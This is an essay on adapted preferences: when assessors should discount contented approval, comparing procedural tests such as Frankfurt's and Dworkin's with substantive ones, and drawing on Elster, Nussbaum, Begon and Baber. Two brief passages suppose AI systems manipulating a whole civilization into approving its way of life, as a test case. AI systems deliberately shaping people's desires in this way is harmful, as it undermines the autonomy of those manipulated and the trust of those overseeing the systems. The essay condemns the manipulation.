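# Procedural and substantive tests for discounting adapted preferences

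## What adapted preferences are and why anyone would discount them

An adapted preference is one that formed or changed to fit a person's circumstances. The term is neutral. Someone who moves north and grows fond of winter has an adapted preference, and so does someone who grew up in servitude and sees nothing wrong with it. Philosophers and economists more often write about *adaptive* preferences, meaning adapted preferences that they consider suspect, though they disagree about what makes them suspect.

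Suppose a health ministry surveys a district that has no clean water and hears almost no complaints. The ministry is an assessor, meaning whoever has to decide how much weight people's approval deserves. It can take the answers at face value and spend its money elsewhere, or it can discount them, which means giving them less weight than such answers would ordinarily get, or none.

Discounting a preference needs a reason, because we ordinarily presume that people's preferences should count. People know a good deal about their own lives that a ministry does not, and giving weight to what they want is also a way of respecting them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, argues for overriding some existing preferences when choosing basic political principles. Yet she still gives some weight to the mere fact that people want something, because she thinks politics should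 come from people and what matters to them.

### The fox and the grapes

The best-known reason for discounting comes from a fable. A hungry fox wants the ripe grapes high on a trellis but cannot reach them, so he declares them too green. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, built an account of adaptive preferences on this story in "Sour grapes", an essay in Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*, and then in his book *Sour Grapes* (2016 edition). The book's chapter on the fable opens with La Fontaine's verse. La Fontaine ends it by taking the fox's side, asking whether this was not better than complaining.

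Elster used the fable to criticize utilitarianism, the doctrine that ranks outcomes by how far they satisfy people's wants. On this view, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them because he was sure he would never get them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

Elster describes preference adaptation as a process that people neither choose nor notice. Wanting many things they cannot have creates an uncomfortable tension, which sets off something like a drive that lowers the value they place on whatever is out of reach. Elster likens this drive to the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for easing the discomfort of clashing attitudes. The process also tends to overshoot, so people end up wanting less than they could have.

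The problem with adapted preferences cannot just be that they form unnoticed, though. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that hunger and tiredness also give people desires without deliberation. For Colburn, the fox is different because the true explanation of his preference has to stay hidden from him. Once he sees that he calls the grapes sour only because they hang too high, he can no longer sincerely call them sour.

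Whole societies may adapt in the same way, and Elster uses the Industrial Revolution in Britain as an example. Suppose that people's wants fitted their means before industrialization, and that industrialization then raised incomes but raised wants faster. To illustrate with invented figures, total satisfaction in the old society is 10, measured by the wants people had at the time. Measured by the wants people have in the industrial society, total satisfaction there is 6, a return to the old life would score 3, and a still richer industrial society would score 9. People in the industrial society are therefore less satisfied than their grandparents were, but they do not want to go back.

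A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to recommend the old society, since 10 is more than 6. A utilitarian who uses only people's rankings of the alternatives cannot recommend either society, because the old rankings favour the old society and the new rankings favour the new one. Elster finds the first result unacceptable and the second useless. In his view, the totals leave out the autonomy that the frustrated industrial population gained when its wants stopped shrinking to fit a narrow life, and this gain can outweigh a loss of satisfaction. He concedes that some of the frustration may have come from unrealistic expectations and not from higher aspirations, and he knows of no simple way to tell the two apart.

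Historical evidence of the same pattern is suggestive at best. *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of the US Army, found more frustration over promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were good. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to inflated hopes. Elster's alternative explanation is that soldiers stop suppressing the wish for promotion once promotion becomes frequent and fair enough to be worth wishing for. The finding fits both explanations, and on either one, an assessor who ranked the services by contentment would have put those with the worst promotion prospects first.

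### Other ways in which wants change

Preferences change for many reasons, several of which do not justify discounting the new preferences. Elster distinguishes the sour-grapes mechanism from five other processes with similar causes or results.

Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning by experience. A farm labourer who would rather stay in the countryside moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If he has learned what city life offers, he should still prefer the city after moving back, but if he has only grown used to his surroundings, his old preference will return. Elster therefore treats reversibility as the sign of adaptation, with the caveat that addictions can also be irreversible and are not learning. When people have learned, their later preferences deserve more weight than their earlier ones because they now know both alternatives.

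Precommitment is the deliberate narrowing of one's own options. For example, some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. They choose the restriction because of a preference they already have, whereas the fox's preference changes because he can't reach the grapes. The order can blur over time, since a couple who chose the barrier may later stay together because of it.

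An employee who misses a promotion might tell herself that her superiors fear her ability. This is wishful thinking, because she is misreading the situation. If she decides instead that the top job was never worth having, she sees the situation correctly but has changed how she values it, as the fox does in most tellings. She might also recognize that she is frustrated and arrange her life around the leisure that a lesser job allows. Elster calls this character planning, the conscious shaping of one's own desires that Stoic and Buddhist writers recommend, and he approves of it. Planners usually come to place a higher value on what they have, rather than devaluing what they lack as the fox does.

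Planning and adapting are harder to tell apart than Elster suggests. He calls adaptation causal and planning intentional, but Colburn objects that planning has causes too. Saying that a planner acts on a desire about her desires doesn't help, since that higher desire may itself be a case of sour grapes. Colburn would instead ask whether the explanation for the change has to stay hidden from the person, since a planner can know exactly why her wants changed and still keep them. That distinction is cleaner, but an assessor who sees only the resulting contentment cannot apply it. Elster himself admits that in the general case one has to look into how the want formed.

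Finally, Elster distinguishes adaptation, which he takes to come from inside the person, from manipulation by other people. The political theorist Steven Lukes had argued that the supreme exercise of power is to give others the desires one wants them to have. Elster doubts that rulers can do this on purpose. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he holds that rulers do instil convenient beliefs and values in their subjects, but only when they are not trying to. The subjects' resignation suits the rulers, but he explains it by the intolerable frustration it spares the subjects. He gives deliberate manipulation a single sentence, condemning it "out of hand" as a violation of autonomy.

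### Lifelong habituation

Unlike the fox, who once wanted the grapes, many of the people whose contentment worries philosophers never wanted the thing they lack. Nussbaum quotes a story by Rabindranath Tagore in which a wife writes to her husband about the unsanitary women's quarters of his house. A doctor had assumed that the quarters caused the women constant pain, but she writes that he was wrong, because neglect does not seem unjust to people who think little of themselves. John Stuart Mill made a related point in *The Subjection of Women* when he wrote that girls learn from their earliest years that their ideal of character is submission.

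Amartya Sen, the economist who co-edited the volume containing Elster's essay, counts lifelong habituation of this kind as adaptation. Nussbaum follows him, citing among others malnourished village women in southern India who did not think of themselves as malnourished. This wider definition covers far more of the cases that matter to a ministry or an aid agency. But the assessor loses most of Elster's clues, because the person has no abandoned desire, no moment of frustration, and no earlier preference that a reversal of circumstances could restore.

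A second problem is that the idea may now apply to everyone. Karavolas (2017) observes in the honours thesis *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy* that nobody chooses from an unlimited set of options and no two people choose from the same set. Karavolas also doubts that some of the standard examples involve preferences. A woman who is ill but reports that she is well is mistaken about her health, which is different from preferring illness. The distinction is useful in practice because a medical examination can correct a mistaken report but may not change an adapted preference.

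### Why adaptation alone cannot be the fault

Some adaptations are harmless. Children who want to fly like birds eventually drop the wish, and Nussbaum thinks they are probably better off. Her other examples are her own childhood wish to be the best opera singer in the world and the hope of basketball stardom in someone who never grows tall. That person will usually turn to other things, though she notes the exception of Muggsy Bogues, a very short man who became a professional star.

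In these cases, as in the fable, the person wanted something, found it out of reach and stopped wanting it, without deliberately planning to. The cases also fail a further condition that Elster sets for trustworthy wants, that the person be free to do otherwise. Nussbaum does not dispute the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that people can rationally envy birds. She argues only that giving up the wish need not be bad. If so, an assessor cannot discount a preference merely by showing that it adapted.

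Dale Dorsey concludes in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) that if adaptive preferences are a problem, it cannot be because they are adaptive. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, a reply, accepts that only some of them are problematic and attributes the problem to an error in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. Nussbaum instead looks at what people go without. For her, the feudal peasant who does not aspire to political equality differs from the short man who gives up basketball because the peasant has a right to political equality, whereas nobody has a right to basketball stardom.

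### Two kinds of test and two kinds of error

Finding an error in reasoning requires a different test from finding a missing right. A procedural test examines how a person holds a preference or came to have it, regardless of what the preference is for. A substantive test assesses what the preference is for, or the conditions the person accepts in having it, against a standard of what is good or just. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly divides accounts of personal autonomy into procedural, or "content-neutral", accounts and substantive ones.

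In the district without clean water, an assessor applying a procedural test might tell a resident that she stopped minding the water because her parents wrongly believed no well was possible there. The assessor would then see whether she is still content. If she rejects her earlier contentment, the assessor has a reason to discount it. An assessor applying a substantive test would ignore how she became content and ask whether everyone should have clean water. If so, her contentment does not show that the district can do without it.

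The procedural and substantive tests can give different results. A monk who has chosen near-starvation after years of reflection may pass the procedural test but fail the substantive one. A well-fed man who loves his comfortable job because a hypnotist told him to may pass only the substantive test.

Any test can lead an assessor to two errors: discounting approval that deserved weight, and trusting approval that did not. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a case in which a woman puts up with a violent husband, explains that some theories treat her acceptance as a failure of rationality or autonomy, while others hold that it can be a sound response to the alternatives open to her. If leaving would put her in greater danger, an official who dismisses her judgment makes the first error and may get her hurt. The ministry makes the second error when it leaves a district without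 water and cites the residents' own answers as its reason.

Nussbaum describes two extreme positions, each prone to one of these errors. Subjective welfarism gives all existing preferences equal standing, and so leaves no way to criticize an injustice that its victims accept. Platonism, in her sense, treats desire as irrelevant to what is good, and so disregards what people have learned from their lives. She finds few unqualified defenders of either today. Between these extremes, a stricter test that discounts more untrustworthy approval is also liable to discount some that deserves consideration.

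### Approval produced on purpose

Engineered approval of a state of affairs is approval that someone has deliberately produced by influencing the people who give it. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film and people in the audience come to want ice cream without knowing why. If they learned of the trick, some might disown the desire, while others might find their own reasons for wanting ice cream and keep the desire.

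The hardest case for every test is a civilization whose members approve of how they live because AI systems persuaded them to. Elster said little about deliberate manipulation because he doubted that rulers were capable of it. Suppose that AI systems are capable of it and have been doing it for so long that the people now alive never wanted anything else. These people have enough to eat, they endorse their desires when they reflect on them, and some of what persuaded them was true. One can condemn the manipulation and still not know how much weight to give the approval of people who grew up with it.

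## Deciding what is to be discounted and for what purpose

People who say they approve of their lives may mean several different things. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020), published in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia*, proposes replacing the word "preferences" with "beliefs", "choices", "desires" and "values". Reports of satisfaction, which most surveys collect, are a fifth category. The five go wrong in different ways, so the assessor should first decide which one is in doubt.

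### What is in doubt

Vasanti, an Indian woman whom Nussbaum interviewed, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, traces this to a mistaken belief. Vasanti had never wanted to be beaten, but she believed, with good reason, that if she left she would have to beg and sleep in the street, because families did not customarily take back a married daughter. Her own family did take her back, and she left once she knew that they would.

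Jayamma, another of Nussbaum's subjects, hauled bricks at a kiln for very low wages and did not protest when women earned less than men for heavier work. Baber thinks that Jayamma had judged her prospects correctly. Her choice shows that she preferred the kiln to the alternatives she had, but not how she would have ranked it against a better job, because nobody offered her one.

The thesis *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a harsher choice, in which a mother who cannot feed her daughter marries her off at ten to a man with a steady income. The mother knows what child marriage does to girls and does not think it good. The philosopher Serene Khader classes such forced trade-offs as adaptive preferences, and the thesis argues that they are not. Whichever is right, the mother's consent is better evidence that the family is starving than that she approves of child marriage.

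People can lose a desire without being mistaken about the facts. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey describes people who stop wanting something because wanting it was making them unhappy, as the Stoics and Epicureans advised. He contrasts them with people who still want it but have learned that their wants change nothing or do not matter. Neither group complains, so an official who counts complaints cannot tell them apart.

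Values are easy to misread in a survey. Baber cites a finding that 96% of women in Rwanda said a husband can be justified in beating his wife. She suspects that many women who give such answers are describing the local rules. Someone who has known only one code of conduct may not distinguish what it permits from what is right. In Nigeria, the share of women who accepted wife-beating fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and Baber attributes such falls to women learning that people elsewhere live differently. Secondary education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice, which fits her explanation. But the figures would look much the same if schooling had changed the women's values.

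If people do hold a value that they adapted to bad conditions, trying to change it can hurt them. The *Hypatia* article predicts that such attempts will cause inner conflict and distress, and leave people less able to act. Its main concern is sacred values, which a community treats as infinitely important, so that even weighing them against something else violates them. These harms come from trying to change a value, though, and a ministry can give a value little weight in its budget without trying to change what people value.

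An accurate report of satisfaction can still mislead. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes Sen's observation that someone ill-fed, unsheltered and sick can score high on happiness after learning to take pleasure in "small mercies". An assessor errs by treating an honest report about mood as information about food and housing.

Asking a different question is sometimes enough to avoid the error. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Jessica Begon points out that people's choices and apparent satisfaction may be unreliable even when their statements about what they would prefer in other circumstances are reliable. The ministry surveying a district without clean water could therefore ask people whether they would rather have a well instead of whether they are satisfied.

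### What the judgment is for

Begon argued earlier, in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), that philosophers use "adaptive preference" in two senses without noticing. A *well-being adaptive* preference is a poor guide to a person's interests. The person typically formed it irrationally and would be better off if she gave it up and got what she then wanted. A *justice adaptive* preference is a poor guide to what people are owed, and someone can hold it for excellent reasons.

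Begon illustrates the difference with figures that Sen used, from a 1944 survey of widows and widowers in India after the Great Bengal Famine. Only 2.5% of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of the widowers, although the widows were more often malnourished. A government that allocated health care based on complaints would have treated the men first.

Suppose one of these widows eats less so that her children can eat more. She may care more about their health than her own, or expect them to support her later. If her circumstances are unlikely to change, this may be the best she can do by her own standards. An assessor asking whether she is managing her life sensibly should trust her judgment. But an assessor dividing up a health budget should give her acceptance of hunger no weight, because it is no reason to spend less on her than on a man who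 complains. The survey cannot show how many widows reasoned this way and how many simply believed they were well, but Begon's distinction does not depend on the proportion.

The fox who persuades himself that he does not want the grapes he cannot reach would be better off if he wanted them and got them, so his preference is a poor guide to his welfare. But nobody owes him grapes, so his self-deception is not the state's concern. If a hostage has grown attached to her kidnapper and wants to stay, her preference is a poor guide both to her welfare and to what she is owed, since freedom would be better for her and she is entitled to it.

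Begon's distinction matters only to an assessor who thinks that people are owed some things however content they are without them. A welfarist holds that people's interests directly determine what they are owed, so for a welfarist the two senses are the same. Even an assessor who accepts the distinction has to be careful about which question a person is answering because, as Begon notes in the later chapter, someone may be right about what everyone is owed and wrong about whether she has received it.

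A third purpose is choosing institutions. More is at stake here because one person's adapted preference can reduce what other people get. Begon discusses this in connection with capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something, whether or not a person takes them up. Nussbaum hopes that people from different cultures can agree on the capabilities a flourishing life requires. Begon would leave out of that agreement anyone's rejection of an opportunity she has never had. A woman who has never been able to earn her own money may think earning is unimportant, but her opinion should not remove the opportunity for everyone else.

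The verdict also depends on what a society can provide. Begon imagines people in the 16th century who were as deprived as the Indian widows and equally content. In her view, their preferences were not justice adaptive, because nobody at the time could reasonably expect better health. An assessor who follows her must therefore know what was achievable as well as what people said.

### What form the discount takes

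The most severe discount is exclusion, which Begon recommends for justice adaptive preferences. She excludes these preferences only from the decision about what people are owed, and people remain free to act on them. She notes that most capability theorists would not force anyone to use an opportunity they do not want. Exclusion can also be temporary, since Begon would count people's views once they had experienced the opportunities they lacked.

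A milder discount only lowers the weight given to people's preferences. Nussbaum, as quoted by Begon, gives people's desires "a modest ancillary role" in political justification. Wide agreement can confirm a list of capabilities that moral argument already supports, but if the majority's desires conflict with the argument, the argument takes precedence. In such a conflict, giving desires less weight is hard to distinguish from excluding them. An assessor who claims only to have reduced the weight of people's approval should be able to describe a case in which their approval would have changed the decision.

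Finally, an assessor can treat a suspicion of adaptation as a reason to find out more before assigning any weight. This inquiry should usually come first, because it may show that the problem is a missing fact, as it was for Vasanti, or an ambiguous survey question. It also protects against a bias. In a handbook chapter, *Adaptive Preferences*, Khader argues that people who define adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy are especially likely to discount what deprived people think, and she prefers a definition based on well-being. But inquiry has drawbacks too. A request to weigh sacred values may offend the people who hold them, and a district goes without water while the ministry investigates.

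### Whether there is anything to discount

Baber doubts that most of the standard cases involve adapted preferences. Her argument depends on separating preferences from desires. A desire, as she thinks Nussbaum uses the word, is a felt craving. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given the relevant information, and people can have one without feeling anything. For example, Baber has trained herself to eat vegetables and tofu, so she no longer craves bread and cheese, but she still prefers them and would go back to them if they stopped making her gain weight.

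Nussbaum describes malnourished village women in southern India who showed no anger about their conditions until a government programme arrived. They then demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum concludes that the programme challenged entrenched preferences. Baber replies that the women had always preferred clean water and had now learned that protest might get it for them. If Baber is right, a policy of satisfying preferences would have favoured providing clean water from the start, and the women's earlier silence is no objection to such a policy.

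Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change. During the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery that gave Stockholm syndrome its name, one hostage begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and hostages went on defending their captors after their release. Baber thinks such changes are rare. The women in Nussbaum's stories, unlike the hostages, took better options when they appeared.

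The women's later protests are weaker evidence for Baber's account than she suggests, because they also fit Elster's. He treats reversibility as the mark of adaptation, so he too expects people to want the better option again once they can have it. Baber's definition of a preference as whatever someone would choose with full information makes the dispute harder to settle, because anyone who changes her mind after learning something can then be said to have had the new preference all along. Asking the women beforehand whether they would like clean water would have given better evidence of what they wanted than either the silence Nussbaum relied on or the later demands Baber cites.

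Begon would reply to Baber that sensible choices among bad options can still mislead a government about what people are owed. The two are close on policy, since Baber wants governments to offer people better options rather than supply more of the least bad one. They differ over people who know the alternatives, can have them, and still decline them. Baber grants that some women may, with full information, prefer a code that subordinates them. Her theory gives that preference full weight, and an assessor who hesitates to give it full weight needs a further reason.

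Dorsey denies that adaptation could be a reason to discount a preference. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey objects to philosophers who treat adaptive preferences as a special problem and revise their theories of morality, well-being or justice to deal with it. Two cases from Begon support this objection, though she uses them to criticize procedural accounts. One woman has never questioned that she will undergo genital cutting, and another has never questioned that she will not. Most people would be suspicious only of the first woman's preference. The way the preferences were formed cannot explain this difference, since neither woman has reflected on the matter. If the explanation is that cutting is harmful or unjust, the assessor can appeal to that directly, without mentioning adaptation.

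One reply is that some adaptations are themselves faulty. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* describes the fault as an error in reasoning, but an assessor would then have to look for the error and could not infer it from the adaptation.

A better reply is that adaptation can make reports of satisfaction poor evidence of living conditions without being a fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people with clean water say they are content, compared with 20% of people who have just lost it. A contented answer is then good evidence that someone has clean water. If the second group adapts until 85% of them say they are content, the ministry can learn almost nothing about the water from that answer, even though nobody has reasoned badly. Dorsey's argument is therefore strong against discounting a desire merely because it is adapted, but much weaker against discounting a report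 of satisfaction that an assessor wants to use as evidence of living conditions.

Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences more directly. In the test that Breakey quotes from him, such a preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. Its origin need not be autonomous, so long as she could keep it autonomously. Breakey supports this with the case of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult she loves the game, and being forbidden to play would be a real loss to her. Her parents acted wrongly, but that is no reason to disregard what she wants now.

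In an abstract for the *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society*, Annalisa Costella proposes a stricter standard, under which adaptation is irrational when people come to prefer the restricted set of opportunities itself. If a woman is shut out of a profession and comes to prefer running a household, that alone is no sign of irrationality. She fails Costella's standard if she would now rather the profession stayed closed to her, even though she could ignore it if it opened. She might still pass Bruckner's, since she might endorse her preference on reflection. Costella's standard needs an exception for people with good reasons to limit their own options, such as Elster's couples who marry partly to make leaving harder.

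Breakey accepts much of Bruckner's defence but limits its political consequences. He thinks an adapted preference can be autonomous and give the person who holds it good reasons to act, but that we can still be cautious about some of its political roles. Amy's love of tennis is a good reason to let her play, but not to let other parents train their children as hers did, even if those children would grow up to be grateful.

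## Asking whether people endorse their own desires

Bruckner's defence of adaptive preferences leaves open what endorsing a preference involves. The usual answer comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (in Watson (1982), *Free Will*). His account of free will supplies the endorsement test, a procedural test of whether a person, on reflection, wants to have the desire she has. An assessor can reasonably start with this test because most of it requires only a conversation.

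### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have some other desire. Frankfurt thinks animals have only first-order desires.

A person can have a second-order desire without endorsing the desire it is about. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and believes he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly put it out of his own reach before the craving starts. Frankfurt is more interested in which desires people want to act on. He calls the desire that moves someone to act that person's will, and he calls wanting a particular desire to be one's will a *second-order volition*. For example, a man has a second-order volition if he wants his desire to concentrate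 on his work to prevail over his other desires.

Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts who have the same irresistible addiction. The unwilling addict hates his craving and always loses his struggle against it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. In Frankfurt's view, siding with that desire makes it more truly his own, so he can meaningfully say that he takes the drug against his will. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, but he does not care which of them moves him. He may plan carefully how to get the drug, yet he never considers whether he wants the craving to move him.

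Frankfurt calls an agent with no volitions about its own desires a "wanton", and denies that wantons are persons. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this a bit stipulative, since we would ordinarily still call such an adult a person. An assessor need not settle the point, but she will meet people who have never considered whether they want the desires they have. She should not record them as passing the test, because they have neither endorsed nor rejected those desires.

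Frankfurt's willing addict resembles many people who have adapted to a life they cannot leave. He would take the drug whether or not he approved, and so Frankfurt says his will is not free. But he also wants the craving to move him, so in Frankfurt's view he takes the drug of his own free will. On the same account, a woman with no way out of her village can still stay there willingly. Elster, by contrast, trusts people's wants only if they are free to do otherwise.

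Frankfurt requires little of how people form second-order volitions. These need not be moral judgments, and he allows that people may form them capriciously. Passing the test therefore shows which desire a person wants to act on, but not that she has thought about it well.

### Wholeheartedness

Second-order desires can also conflict. A wife might want her devotion to her husband to prevail on some days and her anger to prevail on others. Frankfurt said in 1971 that such an unresolved conflict may leave a person with no second-order volition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that he later required identification with a desire to be "wholehearted" for the resulting action to count as free. A wholehearted person may still feel tempted, but she is settled about which desire she wants to prevail.

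In his survey article *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, John Christman quotes Frankfurt's 1987 definition of a decisive endorsement as one a person makes without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would require her to change her mind. Frankfurt compares this to checking a sum. A person could go on checking forever, but she has a reason to stop once she is confident that another check would give the same answer.

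### Dworkin's condition on influence

Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, added a condition about what influences people's endorsement of their desires. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) holds that autonomous people identify with their desires, goals and values, and that nothing has influenced this identification in a way that makes it alien to them. He calls the second requirement *procedural independence*. Hypnosis and deception violate it because they subvert people's ability to reflect critically. Good teaching also changes what people want, but it meets the requirement because it improves that ability. Vice (1999) observes in *Personal Autonomy* that the condition cannot demand freedom from all outside influence, since everyone begins adult life with desires acquired from other people.

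In his 1988 book, *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*, Dworkin stopped requiring that autonomous people identify with their desires. He redefined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or change them. Vice gives two reasons for the change. Dworkin had come to think that brainwashing is objectionable because it interferes with this capacity, rather than with any particular identification. He also noticed that people can identify with a desire one day and reject it the next, whereas he wanted autonomy to describe a whole life or a long stretch of one. Vice objects that someone could have this capacity but never get to use it, and live entirely under another person's control.

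An assessor can best use people's capacity to reconsider a desire as a supplement to their actual endorsement of it. Their approval is informative if they could have withheld it, since people incapable of reconsidering would have approved anyway.

### Questioning a contented servant

An assessor could put the test to someone in five steps, of which the last two come from Dworkin's work:

- What do you want here, and do you ever want the opposite?
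- When those wishes conflict, which one do you want to win? If it began to fade, would you try to revive it?
- Do you have any doubts about that? What could you learn that would change your mind?
- Who taught you to see it this way? Did they lie to you, hide anything, or punish you for asking?
- If you decided that you had been wrong, could you come to want something else?

The answers need careful reading because, as Christman points out, "identifying" with a desire can mean acknowledging it or approving of it. A servant who says "that's just how I am" has only acknowledged his desire. If acknowledgement were enough, the unwilling addict would pass, since he knows that the craving is his. But requiring approval would rule out many traits that are plainly people's own even though they don't approve of them. Vice proposes a middle course, in which people accept a trait as part of themselves,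 perhaps with regret. This may be enough for autonomy, but an assessor who wants to know whether people approve of their lives needs more, because she would expect regretful acceptance from people who have given up hope.

Vice applies Dworkin's conditions to Stevens, the English butler who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. Stevens spends his best years serving Lord Darlington, an aristocrat who promotes friendship with Nazi Germany. Suppose a labour inspector interviews him at the height of his career. Stevens wants to serve, though he also has conflicting feelings, as on the night he keeps waiting on guests while his father dies upstairs. He wants his wish to serve to prevail, and he is proud that it did that night. He has thought at length about what makes a butler great and sees no reason to doubt his answer. Nobody hypnotized him or lied to him about what service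 involves; he learned its ideals from his father, also a butler, and from others in the profession. He also reflects constantly, so he seems to have the capacity that Dworkin requires.

Stevens passes the test, and Vice takes this as evidence against it, because she reads the novel as a study of a man who fails to govern his own life. Late in the book, Stevens comes close to agreeing when he says he cannot even claim to have made his own mistakes. Vice would require a more radical kind of reflection and the ability to act on its results, and she thinks judging whether someone meets this standard means looking at the content of their values.

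Frankfurt's defenders could answer that people often regret what they once did wholeheartedly, so an old man's regret does not show that the younger man's endorsement was not his own. Even so, the inspector can learn from Stevens, who reflects on how to be a great butler but hardly at all on whether a life of service is worth living. When she asks about doubts, she should ask about the ideal itself as well as his success in living up to it.

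### Why second-order desires should have authority

If a second-order volition makes a first-order desire someone's own, something must make the second-order volition her own too. If that takes a third-order desire, the third-order desire will need a fourth-order one, and so on. Frankfurt anticipated this regress and answered that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his wish to work can say that no further question remains about whether he wants to want this.

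In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters examines Frankfurt's later attempts to stop the regress and doubts that they succeed. One attempt relies on satisfaction, which Frankfurt defines as having no inclination to change one's condition. Lacking that inclination is not another desire, so nobody has to endorse it. But satisfaction is an awkward standard for judging adapted preferences, because people who have thoroughly adapted to their condition also have no inclination to change it.

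In "Free Agency", Gary Watson thinks the regress points to a deeper mistake, since second-order volitions are simply more desires. Adding them to a conflict increases the number of contenders without giving any of them authority. A person might care as little about which second-order desire wins as the wanton does about which of his cravings wins. A decisive commitment might end the regress, but then the commitment itself would give a desire its authority, and the orders of desire would be unnecessary.

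Watson replaces the distinction between orders of desire with a distinction between desiring and valuing. People's values are the principles and ends they would defend, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as making for a good life. A woman brought up to think divorce is always wrong might still recoil from it even though she has decided that nothing justifies staying in her marriage and so does not value staying married. Watson also notes that people usually deliberate about what is worth doing rather than which desires to have. An assessor who follows him can ask, "Do you think this is a good way to live, and why?" Most people would find that easier to answer than whether they want to want something.

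Marilyn Friedman's objection, which Christman reports, also applies to Watson's version. A woman might hate washing the dishes but make herself do it because she was brought up to believe it is her duty. Under the endorsement test, her sense of duty takes priority over her resentment, yet the resentment may reveal more about who she is. The example is not conclusive, since someone who reluctantly keeps a promise also overrides her feelings, and few would say that her reluctance is her true self. But an assessor who sets aside every desire that people disown may set aside the only dissent they express, so she should record those desires along with the endorsement.

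### When adaptation reaches the higher desires

Frankfurt's test works best on people who have adapted incompletely. If a woman has learned to want a confined life but wishes she didn't want it, her second-order volition shows the conflict. If she has adapted so fully that she approves of her desire, the conflict disappears and she passes. Watson raises the possibility that the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth to like their assigned social positions, have effective second-order volitions. He concedes that his own account faces the same difficulty, since conditioning can shape values as well as desires.

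Such thorough adaptation may be common outside fiction, because upbringing often shapes ideals directly. A girl who has absorbed the ideal of submission that Mill described will approve of her own submissive wishes. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, gives the milder example of a student who reflects on which degree to choose, faces no coercion and endorses her choice wholeheartedly, although socialization has influenced her interests. Walsh cites a 2012 OECD study which found that boys and girls who were equally good at mathematics and science had markedly different aspirations. The finding suggests that a whole population could pass the endorsement test even if upbringing partly explained what its members wanted, though it does not prove that any particular girl's choice was not her own.

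Dworkin's condition of procedural independence deals with some of these cases. Christman imagines a hypnotist who instructs someone to keep identifying with a desire even after she learns about the hypnosis. Her endorsement could be as decisive as Frankfurt requires, but it would fail Dworkin's condition. Irving Thalberg objected that the condition starts the regress again, because an act of identification would need a higher-level act to establish its independence, and that act would need another.

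The regress stops if procedural independence depends on what caused the endorsement rather than on a further endorsement. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) accordingly separates structural accounts such as Frankfurt's from procedural accounts such as those of Dworkin, Christman and Alfred Mele. But a person who has been successfully deceived cannot report the deception, so the assessor has to do more than ask her and must investigate. Upbringing is also harder to judge than hypnosis, because parents can teach deference without lying to their children or making them worse at reasoning about other things.

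Walsh defends procedural accounts partly because they allow people to choose deference. She warns that officials risk paternalism if they declare some ways of life non-autonomous regardless of what people think of them.

### Frankfurt's answer to manipulation

Frankfurt accepts that someone else may have produced a person's endorsement. In a note to the 1971 essay, he supposes that another person deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction. Both may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on a light. In "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975), he argues more generally that how a person came to identify with a desire is irrelevant to whether he acts on it freely.

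The best argument for Frankfurt's view is that nobody chooses the influences that first form their character. Suppose one woman got her values from a manipulator and another got the same values from her parents. Both may now reflect on those values equally well and be equally committed to them. Dismissing only the first woman's values would add to the wrong the manipulator did her. An assessor who accepts Frankfurt's view can still condemn the manipulator.

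Accepting it would cause a problem, however, if the assessor also let endorsement settle how much approval counts. Suppose a government makes people want to obey but leaves them wishing they didn't want to. The assessor would discount their obedience. If the government also made them approve of wanting to obey, she would have to give their approval full weight, so the government would get a better verdict by manipulating people more thoroughly.

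The assessor can avoid this result by accepting Frankfurt's answer only for his own question, which was about freedom and responsibility. People may act freely on desires that someone implanted in them, and others may have good reason to let them, even if their approval isn't evidence that the government's policy is good. But she then needs something besides endorsement to decide how much their approval counts. If she relied on endorsement alone to assess the civilization that AI systems persuaded to approve of its way of life, she would have to give its people's wholehearted approval full weight, even if the same systems could have made them approve just as wholeheartedly of the opposite way of life.

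## Asking how the desires were formed

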